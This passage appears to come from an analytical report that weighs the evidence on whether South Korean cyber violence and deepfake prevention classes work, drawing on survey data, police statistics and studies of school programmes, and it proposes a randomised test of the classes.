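The main source is the Cyber Violence Survey, which the KCC started in 2013. The 2025 round ran from September to early November and covered 9,296 pupils, from fourth grade to the end of high school, and 7,521 adults aged 19 to 69, according to Digital Today. It found that 42.3% of the pupils and 15.8% of the adults had suffered or committed cyber violence.

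### The survey results by year

| Year | Teenagers | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| 2022 | 41.6% | 9.6% |
| 2023 | 40.8% | – |
| 2024 | 42.8% | 13.5% |
| 2025 | 42.3% | 15.8% |

Park (2024) gives the 2021 rates in *Preventing Cyberbullying in Primary Schools*, and Asia Economy reported the 2022 rates. The 2024 rates are calculated from the yearly changes reported by Digital Today. The 2023 figure, 40.8%, comes from *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (Baek and Park, 2025), a study of deepfake sex crime for a public foundation in Gyeonggi province. The study presents the figure as young people's experience of digital sex crime, but it is almost certainly the rate for all cyber violence, because it is so close to the overall rates for 2022 and 2024.

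Between 2021 and 2022 the teenage rate rose by 12.4 percentage points while the adult rate fell by 6.1. A change in behaviour seems unlikely to explain such large movements in opposite directions in a single year. *The Impact of COVID-19 and Exposure to Violent Media Content* (Lee, Schulz and Lee, 2024) used only the 2019 and 2020 rounds because the questions or answer formats differed in other years. The survey also moved online in 2020. A new questionnaire may therefore explain part of the teenage rise, as may pupils' return to normal school life.

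For adults, the result depends heavily on the starting year. Their rate has risen by almost two-thirds since 2022 but has hardly changed since 2021.

The headline rate is also a poor measure of what classes on conduct are meant to change, because it counts victims and perpetrators together. In 2023, 21.6% of teenagers were victims only, 4.0% were perpetrators only and 15.3% were both. If all the teenagers in the last group stopped abusing others but still suffered abuse, the headline rate would stay the same. The share who had abused somebody, about 19%, would be a better measure.

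### Sampling error in the 2025 results

In 2025 the teenage rate was 0.5 points lower than a year earlier and the adult rate was 2.3 points higher. Each round questions a different sample, so small changes can arise by chance. The 95% margin of error for a change between two years is

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂],

where p is the rate in each year and n the number of people questioned. This formula assumes simple random sampling, in which each person is equally likely to enter the sample and one person's selection does not affect another's. The results below also assume that the 2024 samples were as large as those in 2025.

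- **Teenagers:** the margin is about 1.4 points, so chance alone could easily produce a fall of 0.5.
- **Adults:** the margin is about 1.1 points, and the rise of 2.3 is twice that.

The true margin for teenagers is wider, which makes the fall even less meaningful. Lee and colleagues explain that the survey selected whole classes, and classmates tend to give similar answers, partly because they may have been involved in the same incidents. The adult rise is more robust, because it would be outside the margin unless the sampling variance were over four times as large as assumed in the formula.

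Among adults who had abused someone, 57.6% said they felt justified afterwards, 18.9 percentage points more than a year earlier. Teenagers who had abused someone most often said they felt sorry (60.8%). Both groups most often gave retaliation as their motive. A lesson on why abuse is wrong may have little effect on people who believe the other person started it.

### Why coverage and satisfaction are weak evidence

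Of the 10.4% of adults in the 2022 survey who had received prevention education, 91.8% called it helpful. This does not show that the education reduced harm, because someone can find a lesson helpful for explaining where to report abuse and still insult strangers online. People who choose to attend are also more likely to approve of the subject.

A far larger share of teenagers than adults had received the education, and a far larger share also had experience of abuse, 41.6% against 9.6%. Because the two groups differ in many other ways, this gap does not show that the lessons caused abuse, and a lower rate among teenagers would not have proved that they worked.

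The coverage figure also does not measure the commission's own teaching. Asia Economy gives a single rate, not broken down by provider, and it is unclear whether respondents were asked who gave the lesson. Schools are legally required to teach school violence prevention, as 브라이언임팩트's *2024 IMPACT REPORT* (2025) notes. Much of the 88.7% coverage among teenagers probably comes from lessons that did not involve the commission.

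The commission's classes are too small for the survey to detect their effect. South Korea has about 3.9 million pupils in the grades the survey covers, according to 박 (2026), in *‘야차룰’로 싸움 붙이고 영상 유포…학폭 피해응답률 2.9% 역대 최고*. Even if all of the 100,000 people NIA planned to recruit in 2026 were pupils in those grades, they would make up less than 3% of the total. If the classes then halved the rate of cyber violence among everyone who attended, the national rate would still fall by only about half a percentage point that year, well within the margin of error.

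Larger influences can easily hide a change of that size. Lee and colleagues found that teenagers reported less victimisation in 2020 than in 2019, although the pandemic had moved much of their lives online. Disputes that start at school often continue on the phone, so fewer days at school may have led to fewer such disputes. *Adolescent Cyberviolence in South Korea* (2026), which used answers from more than 56,000 young people between 2017 and 2024, also found lower rates in 2020–2022 than before or afterwards. Someone who looked only at the trend could have credited the KCC's expanded remote teaching with the fall and blamed the classes for the later rise.

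Good teaching can even raise the figures, because pupils who learn what counts as abuse may report things they previously put up with. The education ministry's separate survey of school violence suggests that perception matters. The share of pupils who said they were victims rose from 2.5% to 2.9% in 2026, while the share who admitted violence fell from 1.1% to 0.8%. The ministry thinks victims and perpetrators may see the same act differently. Cyber violence made up only 7.0% of the types of harm reported in that survey, which implies roughly 0.2% of all pupils were victims of it. The Cyber Violence Survey's figure of 42.3% also counts perpetrators and covers a much broader range of conduct.

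### Deepfake crime and removed content

Official figures on sexual deepfakes rose sharply in 2024. Baek and Park compile police statistics and the content standards commission's requests to have such videos removed or blocked.

| Year | Offences in police statistics | Reports to police | Removal or blocking requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 259 | 156 | 1,913 |
| 2022 | 170 | 160 | 3,574 |
| 2023 | 168 | 180 | 7,187 |
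| 2024 | 550 | 964 | 23,107 |

In *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by South Korean teens nearly double*, Yoon (2025) reports that police accused 556 teenagers of deepfake sex crimes in the first eight months of 2025, already more than in the whole of 2024. Teenagers' share of all suspects fell to 59.4%, from 78.9% in the figures to September 2024, but only because the number of adult suspects grew faster than the number of teenage suspects, which was still rising.

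The increase has continued in at least one data series. The content standards commission ordered 16,179 sexual deepfakes removed or blocked in the first half of 2026 (박, 2026, *올해 상반기에만 디지털성범죄 3만 3869건 삭제·접속차단*). These made up nearly half of its decisions on digital sex crime, up from about a quarter in 2024.

Such figures would be a serious embarrassment for any programme that claimed to have stopped deepfake abuse. They are less useful for judging whether the classes helped at all, since the tools became easier to use and things might have been worse without any teaching. The authorities also changed what they counted and how hard they looked:

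- **Law:** amendments in late 2024 made it a crime to watch sexual deepfakes, and to make them even with no intention of distributing them. Some pupils whom police could not have charged in 2023 now appear in the statistics.
- **Policing:** the amendments also extended undercover investigations to cases with adult victims. Arrests for online sexual violence of all kinds rose from 2,406 to 3,557 in the year to October 2025, as 송 reports. A later crackdown led to 1,506 arrests, and 46.9% of the suspects were teenagers, according to 서울신문's *사이버성폭력 피의자 절반이 10대…해외 서버·SNS 유포망 집중 수사* (2026).
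- **Reporting:** a series of cases at universities and schools drew national attention in 2024. In a later education ministry survey, 97.2% of pupils knew about the school cases. People who had heard about them were probably more likely to go to the police.

Reporting could still increase a lot. Asia Business Daily's *60% of Teen Victims of Online Sexual Exploitation "Told No One"* describes a government survey of 4,203 middle and high school pupils, of whom 201 had received unwanted sexual requests online. Nearly 63% of those 201 had told nobody, and only 4% had used a platform's reporting function. If a class persuaded more such pupils to speak up, recorded harm would rise even if actual harm stayed the same.

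One measure did improve in 2025, when internet companies removed or blocked 140,996 items of illegal sexual content, 22.2% fewer than the year before (Kim, 2026, *Naver, Google, and Kakao Removed or Blocked 140,000 Cases*). The total covers 83 companies and includes secretly filmed videos and child abuse material as well as deepfakes. The KMCC credited the companies' preventive systems, which stopped more than a million uploads during the year, and did not mention its own classes.

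The companies' systems are a plausible explanation, but fewer removals do not necessarily mean less abuse. Reports to the companies fell by 17.7%, and the companies acted on about 76% of them, down from roughly 80% in 2024 if the published percentages are correct. The other reports were duplicates or concerned posts that had already disappeared or content that was not illegal. Some abusers may also have moved to services outside the 83.

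### Studies of lessons and awareness

Studies of particular lessons are more informative than national totals because they follow people who took the lessons. The studies described here looked at other organisers' lessons, or at no lesson at all, so none tested the commission's classes.

*Development and Application of Ethics Education STEAM Projects using DeepFake Apps* (Hwang, Choe and Han, 2021) describes a ten-lesson project in which eighteen fifth-graders made deepfakes by putting faces into film clips, read news about misuse, studied copyright and image rights, and discussed their videos. Their average score on an ethical awareness questionnaire rose from 100.3 before the project to 113.5 after it, an increase unlikely to be due to chance.

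Scores rose clearly for respect and for participation, which included helping others. The increase for responsibility, meaning a sense of the consequences of one's own actions, was small enough to be due to chance. Hwang and colleagues point out that pupils had scored well on responsibility from the start. Even so, it is probably the most relevant of the three to whether a child would misuse such an app.

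In a second project, 20 gifted fourth-graders used the apps to animate the faces on banknotes and picture themselves in future jobs. The teachers observed this group but did not test it. Neither project had a comparison class or measured what pupils later did online. Pupils tested after ten lessons on ethics may also have given the answers they thought their teacher wanted.

In a Sogang University study, *The effects of digital ethics awareness on reducing unethical behavior*, Park and Na (2026) analysed 1,020 online survey responses. People with greater awareness of digital ethics reported less unethical behaviour. The link was stronger among people with good digital skills but little motivation of their own to act well. Park and Na found no significant evidence that awareness worked by making people reflect more on their own thinking, although they had expected it to.

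The survey paper describes awareness as reducing unethical behaviour, but a survey of this kind cannot establish that. Considerate people may both take an interest in ethics and behave well, and people who behave badly may play down ethical rules to excuse themselves. Nor do the two studies together show that lessons improve conduct by raising awareness. They measured awareness in different ways, and a small gain in questionnaire scores after a school project may not have the same effect on conduct as a conviction built up over years.

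Lack of awareness may not be the main problem. Baek and Park argue that young people already know that digital sex crime is wrong and hurts victims. In their view, most existing classes treat pupils as potential victims or offenders and give them rules to follow. Baek and Park would rather treat pupils as bystanders and teach them how other people cause further harm after a video has spread. For example, many people think they should tell a woman that they have found a sexual video of her. Repeated messages like this can add to her distress, so Baek and Park recommend contacting the police or a specialist agency instead.

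Their evidence that current teaching has failed is weak, since it rests on the mislabelled 40.8%. The proposal is still sensible, because pupils can know that something is a crime and still laugh when a friend does it. It gets some support from an education ministry survey in Yoon's report, in which 62.2% of middle school pupils and 47.7% of high school pupils said that people make deepfakes "as a prank".

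### The Blue Tree Foundation's programmes

The closest thing to a test of harm comes from the Blue Tree Foundation, a charity that works against school violence. Its Blue Elephant programme, supported by Samsung, teaches primary school pupils to prevent cyberbullying. Park analysed answers from 1,499 pupils who were questioned before and after the programme. Afterwards, they reported less victimisation, were more likely to defend victims and felt better able to deal with bullying.

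However, proactive aggression, which means using aggression deliberately to get something, increased. Park suggests that pupils may become more aggressive towards the end of a school year, or may have learned to recognise aggression in themselves. Both explanations are reasonable, but they also weaken the evidence that the programme reduced victimisation. If the time of year can raise aggression, it might also lower victimisation, and if lessons change how pupils interpret the questions, every before-and-after comparison becomes doubtful. Comparing the results with those of similar pupils who had not yet taken the programme would have helped to test these explanations, but Park describes no such group. Only about 300 pupils answered the follow-up questions five weeks later, too few for Park to include in the analysis, so the study does not show whether the improvement lasted.

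The foundation's other main programme is closer in content to the commission's classes. It covers digital etiquette, cyber violence, privacy, copyright, digital literacy, online identity and empathy, and has reached about 272,000 pupils. The impact report, which comes from a foundation that funds the work, shows that pupils' scores rose in all seven subjects after the 2022 classes, with the largest increases in digital literacy and online identity. The scores measure what pupils know and how they see themselves, and the report does not compare them with the scores of pupils who weren't taught.

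The report's case for the online version is even weaker. The report concludes that online learning works almost as well as the classroom programme because website visitors who took a test scored about 79 out of 100, while pupils in the classroom scored 80. But the visitors chose to take the test, had not necessarily completed a course, and might have scored just as well before using the site. The report plans a long-term study of the programme's effects, which would be more useful than counting visitors again.

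### How the commission could test its classes

The commission could run a much better test at modest cost. NIA already takes applications from about 1,800 schools a year. It could randomly choose which of them receive the class in spring and which in autumn, then survey both groups just before the autumn classes begin. Every school would still get the class. Because all the schools had applied, the two groups would be equally keen on average, and both would have experienced the same news, laws and changes in technology.

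The test would need about 180 of the 1,800 schools if the class lowered the share of pupils who abuse somebody online from 19%, as in the 2023 survey, to 16%. To detect that drop by the usual statistical standards, the commission would need around 5,000 pupils in each group, assuming that similar answers within schools double the required sample. The number of schools is based on 56 pupils per school, the average implied by NIA's 2026 targets. A smaller effect would require more schools.

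The questions would have to cover recent conduct, and pupils would have to answer anonymously, without the instructor or class teacher seeing their answers. Separate questions should cover abuse suffered, abuse committed, and whether pupils had reported an incident or helped a victim. Otherwise, a class that encouraged victims to come forward could appear to have increased abuse.

Deepfakes would be harder to study this way. Few pupils make sexual deepfakes, so even 10,000 pupils might include too few offenders to reveal a change. The commission could instead test whether pupils forward a harmless fake in an exercise, or whether they know how to get a deepfake removed, but neither test would show whether the education prevented crimes.

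It would also need better data on the risks children face. At a parliamentary audit in October 2026, the lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon criticised the KMCC for having no figures on how many minors use anonymous open chats or are harmed in them, and no research on the subject. 안 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 초등생 3명 중 1명 '낯선 사람과 채팅'*, reports that Lee had questioned pupils at one Seoul primary school. A third of those who answered did not know how to report or block someone. One school cannot represent the country, but the commission could usefully ask the same question before and after its own classes.
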